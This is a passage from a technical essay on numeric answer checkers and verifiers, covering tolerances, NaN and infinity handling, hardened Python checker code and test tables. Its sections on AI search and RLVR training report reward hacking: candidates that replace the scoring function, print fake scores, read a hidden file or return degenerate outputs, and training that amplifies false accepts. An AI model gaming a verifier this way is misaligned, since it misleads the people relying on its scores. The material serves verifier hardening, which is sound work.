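A lack of reported failures on Codeforces is somewhat more informative than a lack of them on a practice site. In many Codeforces rounds, contestants can read each other's code and submit a test designed to break it, which is called a hack. Someone who spots a possible 0/0 and builds a test that triggers it expects the hack to succeed. If the checker accepted the NaN, the hack would fail, and the hacker would have a reason to complain and evidence to support the complaint. On a site without hacks, a false accept doesn't obviously harm anyone, so there is less reason to report it.

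The lack of reported failures on Codeforces is weak evidence that numeric checkers in general are safe. Codeforces rounds must use Testlib, whose parser has rejected "nan" for years, so most checkers there never receive one. On a judge with handwritten checkers, the comparison may be the only defence. Operators of such judges could find out whether these failures have occurred by searching the outputs of accepted submissions for "nan" and "inf", if they keep them, but none seems to have published a count.

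## What AI search and training runs did with tolerant checkers

Contestants rarely look for weaknesses in a checker, but AI search systems run into them because they generate thousands of candidates and keep the ones that score highest.

In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes variations on a program, a verifier supplied by the user scores them, and the better programs become the starting point for the next round. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues used it to find mathematical constructions. Each program was a search method with a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, and received the score of the best construction it found. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of attempts against the same verifier.

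### Twenty-six circles in a square

One of AlphaEvolve's problems has become a common benchmark for such systems. The task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

Research groups have scored the circle-packing problem under different rules. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *ThetaEvolve* that AlphaEvolve's version allows no error, while OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, lets circles overlap or stick out of the square by up to 10^-6. They disclose that they used OpenEvolve's rule for their own system, ThetaEvolve, and they treat the strict version as a separate task.

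We can work out exactly how much a tolerance ε is worth here. Take any packing that the tolerant verifier accepts and reduce every radius by ε/2. Two circles that overlapped by ε now just touch, and a circle that stuck out by ε now sticks out by ε/2. The smaller circles therefore fit properly into a square with sides of length 1 + ε. If S is the best possible sum for the original square, the best sum for the larger one is (1 + ε)S. Adding back the 26 half-tolerances gives the best possible score under the tolerant rule:

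(1 + ε)S + 13ε = S + (S + 13)ε

The best known S is about 2.636, so the gain is about 15.6ε. With ε = 10^-6, a search that uses the whole tolerance can score about 0.0000156 too high.

Whether this matters depends on the size of the claimed improvement. Wang and colleagues give 2.634 as the best human result, 2.63586276 as AlphaEvolve's, 2.63598283 as ShinkaEvolve's and 2.63598308 as their own. ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system from the company Sakana AI. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) report in *ShinkaEvolve* that their system passed AlphaEvolve's score in fewer than 150 program evaluations, while earlier systems typically needed thousands.

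ThetaEvolve's packing beats AlphaEvolve's by 0.00012, nearly eight times the gain a tolerance of 10^-6 allows, so the tolerance can't explain the improvement. The arrangements also differ, since only AlphaEvolve's is symmetric. ThetaEvolve's packing beats ShinkaEvolve's by only 2.5 × 10^-7, which a tolerance of 1.6 × 10^-8 would be enough to produce.

Wang and colleagues reduce every radius by 10^-6 to compare their result with AlphaEvolve's on equal terms. This removes any overlap or overhang that OpenEvolve's rule could have allowed. It also lowers the sum by 26 × 10^-6 to about 2.635957, which is still 0.000094 above AlphaEvolve's. The correction is too coarse for the comparison with ShinkaEvolve, however, because the reduced sum falls below ShinkaEvolve's score.

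### A packing checked in exact arithmetic

*A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) checked a packing of this size without any tolerance. A file gives each circle's centre and radius to 50 decimal places. A script reads these decimals as exact fractions and tests 429 inequalities, four for each circle's distance from the walls and one for each of the 325 pairs of circles.

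For a pair, the script tests whether (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² is at least (r₁ + r₂)². Comparing the squares avoids a square root, which usually isn't a fraction, so the script never has to round anything. The packing passes every test, and its radii add up to 2.635983084917607783…

The table compares the scores with this sum. The last row shows the highest score OpenEvolve's rule could give if the exact packing is the best possible.

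| Packing | Sum of radii | Difference from the exact packing |
|---|---|---|
| Best human result before AlphaEvolve | 2.634 | −0.0020 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586276 | −0.00012 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.63598283 | −0.00000025 |
| ThetaEvolve | 2.63598308 | none in the eight decimals given |
| Exact packing | 2.635983084917… | |
| Maximum with a tolerance of 10^-6 | 2.635998721 | +0.0000156 |

ThetaEvolve's score matches the exact sum to every digit given. If its program had found the same arrangement and used the whole tolerance, it would have got the score in the last row. So the program apparently made almost no use of the overlaps that the verifier allowed, perhaps because it was solving the strict problem internally.

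ShinkaEvolve's packing may be the same arrangement with slightly smaller circles. Wang and colleagues describe the two packings as visually close, and reducing each of the 26 radii by 10^-8 lowers their sum by 2.6 × 10^-7, almost exactly the difference between the two sums. A program might shrink the circles this way to guard against rounding.

The precaution is sensible, because a strict verifier that uses ordinary doubles would probably reject even the exact packing. Packomania, a website that collects record packings, lists 78 contacts for this arrangement. Rounding the coordinates to doubles can turn any of these contacts into an overlap of around 10^-16, and it's very unlikely to leave all 78 free of overlap. Reducing each radius by 10^-15 would fix this and lower the sum of the radii by 2.6 × 10^-14. Rounding is therefore a reason for a verifier to allow some error, but nothing close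 to 10^-6.

Rounding in published records can also mislead. Packomania prints the sum as 2.635983084918, which is 4 × 10^-13 more than the exact packing achieves. A system that reproduced the packing perfectly would appear to miss the record, while one that used a tolerance of 10^-13 would appear to break it. Some studies would count that apparent record as progress. *EvoDuet* (Jeong, Kang and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines a discovery as any score better than the previous best, with no minimum margin.

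Nobody has shown that the exact packing is the best possible. The circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square, which limits the sum of the radii to √(26/π), or about 2.877. Agarwal lowers this limit to about 2.717. A verifier could use either limit to reject absurd scores, such as those from the circles with NaN centres described earlier. Neither would detect the use of a tolerance, because even the lower limit is 0.08 above the exact packing's sum, which is about 5,000 times the gain from a tolerance of 10^-6.

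### When a small violation is harmless

A small violation is harmless if someone can turn the output into a valid one without losing the result. The circles meet this condition when the claim is that they beat AlphaEvolve. In reward hacking, the score depends on the violation, so no nearby valid answer has a similar score.

The effect of a tolerance is less obvious when the result is a whole number. The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. If the 593rd sphere had fitted only because the verifier tolerated an overlap, the improvement would have been false.

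Georgiev and colleagues guided this search with a penalty for overlapping spheres. Two spheres of radius 1 overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart, so each pair at a smaller distance d added 2 − d to the penalty. Rounding often keeps the total from reaching exactly zero, but they found that when it was below about 10^-20, a mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. Measuring a nonzero penalty this small takes more than double precision, because doubles just below 2 are about 2.2 × 10^-16 apart.

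*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) similarly separated the search from the final check. The exponent, ω, describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large matrices must grow with their size. AlphaEvolve modified an optimisation program that took about five hours per run on one graphics processor and produced an upper bound on ω in floating-point arithmetic. The researchers then rounded the final solution to fractions and recalculated the bound exactly. Because the formulas contain logarithms, which usually aren't fractions, the researchers replaced each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the direction that kept the bound valid.

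In both cases, the search could use fast approximate arithmetic because nobody took its score as the final result.

### Constraints at sample points only

Some constraints apply at infinitely many points, such as the requirement that a function never be negative. A program that tests such a constraint at a finite number of points can miss violations between them.

Suppose a verifier tests a function at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all eleven points, so it passes, but it equals −1 halfway between them. A verifier that estimates the function's integral from the same points gets 1, but the true integral from 0 to 1 is 0 because the positive and negative parts cancel. A finer grid doesn't solve the problem if the candidate can choose a function that oscillates faster.

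Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit weaknesses like this, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". In their summary, they give the example of a verifier that tests a global condition, such as positivity, only at separate points, but they don't name the problem where this happened. They also mention unreliable queries to cheap language models.

The first problem they tried concerns how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. For each shift from 0 to 1, one multiplies the function by its shifted copy and integrates the product. The score is the smallest of these integrals, divided by the square of the integral of the function's absolute value. Mathematicians had proved that no function can score more than 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always eventually produced a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration and got an impossibly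 high score.

In hindsight, the researchers would allow only bounded step functions that are constant on intervals of a fixed width. For such a function, the integral changes linearly with t between multiples of that width, so its minimum over all shifts is at one of those multiples. A verifier can therefore cover every t by testing only the multiples, and it can compute the integrals as finite sums instead of estimating them.

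Another problem asked for a function whose last change of sign comes as early as possible. If a verifier misses a late sign change, the function gets a better score than it should. Georgiev and colleagues tried a fast floating-point verifier, which they call "leaky", and a slower one that used fractions. They don't describe what AlphaEvolve did with the leaky version. For a related problem about packing spheres in higher dimensions, they had to use extended precision and fractions.

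In some problems, sampling errors always favour the candidate. One task was to find a polynomial whose smallest absolute value on a circle is as large as possible. The smallest value at a set of sample points can never be lower than the true minimum, so sampling can only overstate the score. The researchers rechecked the final polynomials with more sample points. AlphaEvolve had limited opportunity to cheat anyway, because every coefficient had to be 1 or −1, which left it far less freedom than in the problem with arbitrary functions.

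However, an unexpected score isn't proof of cheating. On a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what the researchers thought was the complete answer. When they examined its polynomials, they found that they had overlooked a consequence of their condition that the roots must add up to zero. This led them to conjecture two inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

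A verifier's formula can also contain a mistake. Wang and colleagues found and corrected several typos in AlphaEvolve's evaluation function for another problem, the third autocorrelation inequality. The two systems were therefore solving different problems, so their results aren't comparable.

### Wrong outputs with high scores

Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDiscover* that they found weaknesses in verifiers from earlier studies while building a system in which a coding agent plans its own search. In one of their comparisons, five of the eleven tasks had verifiers with at least one weakness. They describe recurring patterns and did not audit every verifier, so there may be more weaknesses.

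In the clearest numeric example, a signal-processing task, a program has to recover a hidden clean signal. The verifier rewarded smoothness and correlation with the clean signal but didn't check the length of the output. One candidate returned only two samples and scored 0.9259. Two points always lie on a straight line, so a correlation calculated from two samples is 1 or −1, unless the two values in either signal are equal. A line between two points also never changes direction, so it counted as perfectly smooth.

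The table shows the scores before and after the researchers made the verifier check the length.

| Candidate | Original verifier | Corrected verifier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 0.6420 | 0.7286 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.8171 | 0.7635 |
| EvoX | 0.7306 | 0.7288 |
| CORAL | 0.8229 | 0.7790 |
| AgentDiscover | 0.9259 | 0.7948 |
| The clean signal itself | | 0.727 |

The two columns come from different runs, so the differences between them aren't due only to the correction. OpenEvolve's score even went up. All five systems also still score higher than the clean signal, which is a more serious problem. The metric penalises the clean signal for its own oscillations, so a program can gain points by smoothing away real features. Farahbakhsh and colleagues pointed out this fault but left the metric unchanged to keep their scores comparable with earlier work. The corrected scores therefore show which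 system is best at maximising the metric, which may not be the system that recovers the signal best.

In another task, a program had to reorder a table so that consecutive rows start with the same text, which lets a language model reuse earlier computation. The verifier didn't check that the output contained the original rows. One candidate discarded the table, returned the same long row repeatedly, and scored 0.994, compared with 0.737 for the best legitimate result.

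Other candidates interfered with the scoring directly. The signal-processing verifier ran submitted code in the same process that calculated the score. One candidate replaced the correlation function with one that returned 10^9 and got a score of 2 × 10^8. Another printed a line giving its score as 10^9 and exited, and the verifier reported that number. A correlation can't exceed 1, so a range test would have caught both.

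In a task about balancing workloads between processors, the verifier was supposed to keep the next workload secret, but submitted programs could read the file that contained it. Doing so raised their score from 0.25 to 0.44. A range test wouldn't have caught this, because 0.44 is a believable score.

### NaN and infinity in search and training

In all of these failures, the candidates got their scores from finite numbers, some of them absurdly large. The reports show that AI systems exploit numeric weaknesses in verifiers, but they contain no example of a model that passed a check by returning NaN or infinity.

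One possible reason is that a NaN often makes the score NaN instead of raising it. Many search programs replace their best candidate only if `score > best`, which is false when the score is NaN. GRPO, a common training method, generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If one reward is NaN, the average and all the comparisons are NaN too. Unless the software filters them out, the NaNs can then spread to the model's parameters and destroy the model, which the developers would notice quickly.

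A NaN is more dangerous when the verifier uses it in a test but not in the score. In the circle-packing code shown earlier, NaN centres passed every test while the radii still added up to an ordinary number. Training with pass-or-fail rewards has the same weakness, because an accepted NaN gets a reward of 1, like any other accepted answer.

An infinite score would survive in a search because it is greater than every finite score. The candidate that printed its own score used 10^9. If it had printed 1e999 and the verifier had used Python's standard JSON reader, its score would have been infinity, and no later candidate could have beaten it.

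### Training a model on false accepts

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also describes a controlled experiment on how far training can increase false accepts. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. An answer was correct only if every digit was right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

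The researchers first trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on example answers. Of these, 30% were correct, 30% were wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and 40% were answers it rejects. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with the verifier's verdict as the reward, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. About 98% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with half of those among the training examples.

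A simplified model shows how the share of false accepts can grow. Suppose a model chooses between three answers: a correct one with probability g, a false accept with probability h, and one that the verifier rejects. Training adjusts a separate parameter for each and follows the gradient of the average reward. The logarithm of h/g then changes at the rate

(h − g)(1 − g − h)

The verifier gives both accepted answers the same reward, so training reinforces the more common one more often and makes it even more common, unless the two start out equally common, in which case they stay that way.

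In a real language model, the answers share parameters, so reinforcing one kind also affects the others. Let s_G be the direction in which changing the parameters raises the log-probability of correct answers fastest, and let s_H and s_N be the same for false accepts and rejected answers. If q is the share of false accepts among accepted answers, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that q grows exactly when

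(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it grows as false accepts become more common. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour false accepts over correct ones. This may have happened in the digit experiment, since copying a hint is probably easier to learn than applying the rules.

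In a simpler experiment, a small model made a single choice for each input, and the outcome depended on what share of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, correctness improved at first and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout.

The digit verifier compared digits exactly, with no tolerance, but it checked only the last two. Like a checker with a relative tolerance of 10^-6, which ignores everything after roughly the first six digits, it can give a model full reward for an answer that is only partly right. The experiment doesn't show how likely a model is to discover such a shortcut by itself, because the researchers put it in the prompts and the training examples.

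The same work proves that the training records can't reveal false accepts without separate information about which answers are correct, because the verifier produces the same records whether the answers it accepts are right or wrong. The researchers therefore audited some accepted answers to establish whether they were correct, and adjusted the training to make the errors they found less likely. The model answered correctly 97.2% of the time when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when only a quarter were.

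A second experiment had a similar result with a non-numeric verifier. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that mattered. One verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

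For errors in arithmetic itself, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* cites a study by Egashira and colleagues, who added systematic mistakes to a verifier. The effects ranged from slower learning to complete collapse, and the verifier's overall error rate didn't predict which would happen.

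## Testing and hardening a numeric checker

Most of the failures described so far take one or two lines of code to fix. The Python routine below combines these fixes and grades any output that consists of real numbers separated by spaces or line breaks. One function reads a number, another compares two numbers, and a third grades the whole output. The routine should run in its own process, where submitted code can't alter it.

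### Reading a number

```python
import math
import re

NUMBER = re.compile(
    r"[+-]?([0-9]+(\.[0-9]*)?|\.[0-9]+)([eE][+-]?[0-9]{1,3})?")

def parse(token):
    # Stops nan, inf, 0.5x, underscores and enormous exponents.
    if len(token) > 1000 or not NUMBER.fullmatch(token):
        return None
    value = float(token)
    # Stops 1e999, which fits the pattern but overflows to infinity.
    if not math.isfinite(value):
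        return None
    return value
```

The pattern allows an optional sign, digits with at most one decimal point, and an exponent of up to three digits. This excludes "nan" and "inf", as well as some strings that Python's float function accepts but few authors would expect. For example, float reads "0.5_0" as 0.5 because Python allows underscores between digits. It also accepts digits from other scripts, such as Arabic, so the pattern uses [0-9] instead of \d. The fullmatch function requires the whole token to match, so "0.5x" fails instead of counting as 0.5.

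The limits on length and exponent stop a submission from stalling a checker that works with exact fractions. As a fraction, 1e-999999999 has a denominator of a billion digits.

`parse` returns None, Python's value for "nothing", when it can't read a token. If it returned 0 instead, "nan" would pass whenever the right answer is 0.

### Comparing two numbers

```python
def within(p, j, abs_tol, rel_tol):
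    # The scale uses only j, so a huge p can't widen its own limit.
    limit = max(abs_tol, rel_tol * abs(j))
    # True only if the error is small enough. NaN gives False.
    return abs(p - j) <= limit
```

This is the either rule with a separate value for each limit. Like Testlib, it multiplies by |j| to avoid 0/0.

A NaN cannot reach the last line through parse. But another programmer may later pass the function a number the checker has calculated, such as an angle or area, and then only the accept-if form protects against NaN.

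### Grading the whole output

```python
class JudgeError(Exception):
    pass

def check(output, reference, abs_tol, rel_tol):
    # Stops a mistyped tolerance, such as 1e6 for 1e-6.
    if not (0 <= abs_tol < math.inf and 0 <= rel_tol < 1):
        raise JudgeError("bad tolerance")
    wanted = [parse(token) for token in reference.split()]
    # Stops grading against an empty, NaN or infinite reference.
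    if not wanted or None in wanted:
        raise JudgeError("bad reference")
    tokens = output.split()
    # Stops empty, short and overlong outputs.
    if len(tokens) != len(wanted):
        return False
    for token, j in zip(tokens, wanted):
        p = parse(token)
        # One bad value fails the whole output.
        if p is None or not within(p, j, abs_tol, rel_tol):
            return False
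    return True
```

With a relative tolerance of 1 or more, the checker would accept 0 for every question, since the error of 0 against the reference answer j is exactly |j|. If the tolerance is NaN, the comparisons in the first test are false and the routine stops.

The routine raises an error for a bad reference instead of returning False, because the submission may be right. A training program should drop the problem when this happens. If it catches the error and gives a reward of 0, nobody will notice that the reference is broken.

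Python's zip function stops at the end of the shorter list, so without the length test, the loop would never run for an empty output and the routine would return True.

The checker has to test for a missing number with `p is None`. Python treats 0.0 as false, so the shorter `not p` would reject a correct answer of zero. None of these tests should be assert statements, because Python removes those when run with the -O option.

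The routine is for real numbers only. Counts need an exact comparison of integers.

### Honest output that a strict checker rejects

A strict checker can fail correct programs because of their formatting, which makes training measurably less effective. In *ScaleBox*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on 1,200 problems whose reference solutions fail a plain text comparison. The model initially solved 25.09% of a LiveCodeBench test set. Training raised this to 27.24% when text comparison decided the reward, and to 33.15% when a special judge for each problem decided it.

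Text comparison is far stricter than the pattern in `parse`, which rejects only unusual ways of writing a number. The pattern has to allow exponents because programs print some numbers that way by default. Python prints 0.00001 as 1e-05, and C++ prints a double holding one million as 1e+06. Testlib's strict reader, which refuses exponents, would reject both.

The pattern rejects "0,5", "1/3" and "50%". This is reasonable if the problem statement describes the format, since a contestant will discover a formatting mistake on the first test and a model can learn the format. For an older problem, the author can run previously accepted solutions through the new checker and look at each one it rejects.

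Some correct answers are infinite. For example, a fair random walk on a line is certain to return to its starting point, but the expected number of steps is infinite. A problem about this can require a word such as INFINITE, which the checker compares as text before it parses any numbers, so a program that prints "inf" because of an overflow still fails.

In code for AI models, an array can contain infinities or NaNs on purpose. The checker's author should confirm that those entries are intended. The checker can then require NaN, +∞ and −∞ to each appear in the same positions in both arrays, and apply `within` to the other entries.

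If the right answer is finite but too large for a double, the problem setter can ask for its logarithm or have the checker compare exact fractions.

### A test table

The tests below use tolerances of 10^-6. The last column describes a fault that would produce the wrong verdict.

| Reference | Output | Expected verdict | Fault that the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | accept | the checker rejects everything |
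| 0.5 | 5e-1 | accept | the parser refuses exponents |
| 0.5 | 0.5000009 | accept | the tolerance is too tight |
| 0.5 | 0.5000011 | reject | the tolerance is too loose |
| 0.5 | 0.4999989 | reject | the code compares p − j without taking the absolute value |
| 0.5 | nan | reject | the comparison is a reject-if test |
| 0.5 | -nan | reject | a filter looks only for the exact word "nan" |
| 0.5 | inf | reject | the scale includes p |
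| 0.5 | 1e999 | reject | as above, with a filter on the word "inf" |
| 0.5 | 0.5x | reject | the parser ignores trailing characters |
| 0.5 | (empty) | reject | the loop runs over the submitted values only |
| 0.5 | 0.5 0.5 | reject | the checker ignores extra values |
| 0 | 0 | accept | the code divides by the reference |
| 0 | nan | reject | the parser returns 0 for text it can't read |
| 0.5 0.5 0.5 | 9 nan 0.5 | reject | a running maximum loses the error of 8.5 |
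| 1e999 | 5 | judge error | the limit becomes infinite |
| nan | nan | judge error | the checker treats two NaNs as a match |
| (empty) | (empty) | judge error | the checker compares nothing and accepts |

The row with "-nan" matters because C programs on Linux often print the result of 0/0 that way.

None of the tests uses a value exactly at the limit, because the result there depends on rounding. Both 0.499999 and 0.500001 are exactly 10^-6 from 0.5, but the routine accepts the first and rejects the second. The nearest double to each is slightly too high, which puts the first closer to 0.5 and the second further away. An author who needs values at the limit to pass can convert the text of every number, including the tolerance, to a fraction and compare the fractions.

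An author can test whether a set of tests is good enough by breaking the checker on purpose and seeing whether any test fails. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025) does something similar for interactive problems, in which the contestant's program exchanges messages with a judging program. A language model makes small faulty edits to a correct solution, such as swapping < and ≤. The system then favors the judging program that accepts the original and rejects the largest number of faulty versions.

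The table misses at least two faulty edits to the routine above. If someone rewrites the comparison to reject when the error is too large, or adds `p` to the scale, every row still passes because `parse` has already removed NaN and infinity. The author therefore has to test `within` separately, checking that it returns `False` both when `p` is NaN and when `p` is infinite.

### Choosing the tolerance

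A tolerance has to be larger than the errors of correct programs and smaller than the errors of wrong ones. To measure both, an author can collect several correct programs and several plausible wrong ones, run them all on the test data, and compare their outputs with a reference computed to extra digits.

Let G be the largest error that any correct program makes on any test. For each wrong program, take its largest error on any test, since failing one test is enough to reject it, and let B be the smallest of these. A tolerance ε sorts all the programs correctly if

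G ≤ ε < B

If G is greater than or equal to B, no tolerance works, and the author has to change the tests or the problem.

Suppose the task is to compute the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. One wrong program leaves out the last term. Another uses the approximation ln n + γ + 1/(2n), where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.5772. The table shows their absolute errors.

| Program | n = 1 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Largest error |
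|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sum, printed with six decimals | 0 | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 2.8 × 10^-7 | 2.8 × 10^-7 |
| Last term missing | 1 | 0.001 | 10^-6 | 1 |
| Approximation | 0.077 | 8.3 × 10^-8 | less than 10^-12 | 0.077 |

If the tests include only the two larger values of n, no tolerance works, because the approximation is more accurate than the correct program's printed output. Adding a test with n = 1 raises B to 0.077, so any tolerance from 2.8 × 10^-7 up to B works.

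Testing only large cases is risky because the checker can accept a sum with a missing term. With the either rule and ε = 10^-6, the allowed error grows with the sum while the missing term shrinks, so the checker accepts the wrong sum from about n = 84,000 onward.

Setting the tolerance at the geometric mean √(GB) leaves the same safety factor on both sides. Here it is about 1.5 × 10^-4, roughly 500 times larger than G and 500 times smaller than B. That is a fair choice for a contest. For a verifier used in training, a tolerance near G is better, because a model can find wrong answers much closer to the right one than any on the author's list. Printing six decimals can cause an error of up to 5 × 10^-7, so a tolerance of 10^-6 would be twice the largest rounding error, and 10^-5 would be twenty times as large.

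When no accurate reference is available, comparing two correct programs can still give a lower bound on the tolerance. If their answers differ by d on some test, at least one has an error of d/2 or more, so the tolerance must be at least d/2.

Tests on which correct programs disagree are useful for choosing a tolerance. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) discards a generated test input if two accepted solutions give inconsistent outputs, and lists floating-point error as one cause. That's sensible for the final test data, but whoever writes the checker should look at these inputs before discarding them, since they may show that the tolerance is too tight.

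### Constructed answers in exact arithmetic

For a constructed answer, the checker should ignore any score the program reports and calculate the score from the submitted coordinates. Using exact fractions keeps both rounding and NaN out of this calculation.

Take the problem of placing n points in a unit square so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible. This function uses parse from above:

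```python
from fractions import Fraction
from itertools import combinations

def score(tokens, n):
    if len(tokens) != 2 * n or any(parse(t) is None for t in tokens):
        return None
    # Convert the text, not the double, so that 0.1 is exactly 1/10.
    v = [Fraction(t) for t in tokens]
    if not all(0 <= c <= 1 for c in v):
        return None
    points = list(zip(v[::2], v[1::2]))
    m = min((a - c)**2 + (b - d)**2
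            for (a, b), (c, d) in combinations(points, 2))
    # Square root, rounded down to 12 decimals.
    root = math.isqrt(m.numerator * 10**24 // m.denominator)
    return Fraction(root, 10**12)
```

Python's fractions have no NaN or infinity, so min is safe here. m is the exact square of the smallest distance, and the function rounds the square root of m down. For five points at the four corners and the centre, m is 1/2 and the function returns 0.707106781186. The true distance is at least that and less than 0.707106781187. This is the idea behind interval arithmetic, which replaces a number that a computer can't store exactly with a lower and an upper bound.

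When the goal is to maximize the score, the checker should report the lower bound, which may understate the result but cannot overstate it.

Posed this way, the problem also needs no tolerance. A small rounding error in a coordinate changes the distance slightly but breaks no rule, as long as the point stays in the square. Circle packing does need a tolerance, because neighbouring circles touch and a rounding error can make them overlap.

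Interval arithmetic can also check a condition at infinitely many points. Suppose a program must submit a function that is positive everywhere from 0 to 1, and it submits x² − x + 0.3. On the interval from 0.50 to 0.51, x² is at least 0.25 and x is at most 0.51, so the function is at least 0.25 − 0.51 + 0.3 = 0.04. If the checker divides 0 to 1 into 100 intervals of this width, it gets a lower bound of at least 0.04 on every one, which proves the function is positive throughout.

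The same method never accepts a function that dips below zero between sample points, because the lower bound is negative on the piece that contains the dip. A loose bound can also be negative when the function is not, so the checker should try smaller pieces before it rejects the function.

The 2026 bound on the matrix multiplication exponent ω shows how this works for a large calculation. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* proves that ω is less than 2.371177, where the previous bound was 2.371339. The improvement is only 0.000162, so the check has to be much more precise than that. The proof depends on a solution with nearly 7 million numbers, which has to satisfy

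E + MΩ ≥ 8 log₂ 7

Here Ω is the claimed bound, and E and M are quantities calculated from the solution. To be safe, the checker must never overestimate the left side or underestimate the right side.

Whole numbers are enough to bound a logarithm. Since 7^5 = 16,807 is greater than 2^14 = 16,384, log₂ 7 is greater than 14/5, or 2.8. Since 7^6 = 117,649 is less than 2^17 = 131,072, log₂ 7 is less than 17/6, or about 2.833. The true value is about 2.807, and larger powers give closer bounds. A checker would use an upper bound on the right side of the inequality.

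E also depends on several smaller optimisation problems, each of which involves finding the largest possible entropy (a measure of how evenly a probability distribution is spread) under certain conditions. No formula gives this maximum, and an underestimate would make E too large. The researchers therefore take an approximate solution and measure how far it is from meeting the condition for an optimum. If it is off by at most ε, the true maximum is at most 2ε above the entropy they found, and they use that upper limit. A poor approximation weakens the bound on ω but can't make it false.

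### Checkers written by language models

Writing checkers by hand for tens of thousands of problems is impractical, so the builders of large datasets have language models write them. Five studies describe their tests of these checkers, but none reports separately on NaN, infinity or tolerance errors.

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a model decide whether a problem has several right answers. If there is only one, the model picks one of eight ready-made checkers, three of which compare real numbers, with tolerances of 10^-4, 10^-6 and 10^-9. This is a good way to keep a model from writing its own faulty comparison, but three tolerances don't suit every problem. ABC117A, the division problem from the first section, allows an error of 10^-3, so it accepts 33.34 for 100/3, but even the loosest of the three checkers would reject that answer.

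If a problem has several right answers, the model writes a checker. An automatic test then runs the checker with the sample output from the problem statement as both the submission and the reference answer. This catches a checker that rejects the sample, but not one that accepts everything.

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) attacks such checkers. A language model looks for a wrong output that the checker accepts and a right output that it rejects. If the model finds either, it rewrites the checker. The process ends after a set number of consecutive failed attacks. Because the model can be wrong about which outputs are right, it uses only small inputs for these examples, and a second model audits its reasoning.

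They measured the effect on 1,000 CodeContests+ problems that need a special judge, using real submissions.

| Stage | Wrong submissions rejected | Correct submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original CodeContests+ | 82.18% | 95.34% |
| After removing invalid test inputs | 82.08% | 95.50% |
| After rewriting the checkers | 84.04% | 96.62% |
| After adding new test inputs | 96.05% | 96.38% |

The rewritten checkers removed about a quarter of the false rejects and a ninth of the false accepts, so they were more accurate and not just stricter. The new test inputs removed far more false accepts, which suggests that most of the wrongly accepted submissions had passed because no test exposed their mistakes.

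Shi and colleagues examine only one faulty checker in detail, and it doesn't involve arithmetic. The task is to split a phone number into groups with hyphens, and the checker deletes spaces and overlooks a hyphen at the end. But they mention precise geometry among the cases that models struggled with. In under 5% of cases, human experts had to write or repair the checker or the program that validates test inputs.

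In AutoCode, the model writes 40 test cases, each with an output and the verdict it should get, and then three candidate checkers. The system keeps the candidate that gets the most verdicts right. Without this selection step, AutoCode rejects 1.4% of correct submissions instead of 1.2%. That difference is smaller than the 0.3-point margin of error that Zhou and colleagues give for the 1.2%, though they consider the step important. They don't report how it affects false accepts.

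The same model writes the 40 cases and the candidates, so a mistake missing from one is likely to be missing from the other. Even if 2% of the cases the model tends to write involve NaN, a set of 40 will, by chance, contain none about 45% of the time.

Klear-CodeTest has a model write a Python checker and then review it. Fu and colleagues tried this on 700 problems and counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95 of 100 tests. The review raised the number of valid checkers from 334 (48% of problems) to 426 (61%), which they report as a relative gain of 27.5%. The other 274 problems still had no valid checker.

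They say the review mainly added stricter validity checks and more reasonable error tolerances. This is the only one of the five studies to credit better tolerances for part of its result. However, they don't say how large that part was or whether the 100 tests included wrong outputs. If all the outputs were correct, a checker that accepts everything would have scored 100. The review instructions include checking whether the checker returns False for illegal output, but they don't mention NaN or infinity.

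ScaleBox has the clearest test of false accepts. Zheng and colleagues compared judges written by four language models with human-written ones on 27 difficult problems, using 269 correct and 260 incorrect submissions. The models' judges accepted 90.0% to 96.3% of the correct submissions and rejected 84.2% to 88.5% of the incorrect ones, so even the best model's judges accepted about 30 incorrect submissions. The best and worst models differed by about 11 incorrect submissions, close to the average of 10 per problem, so the ranking may not be reliable.

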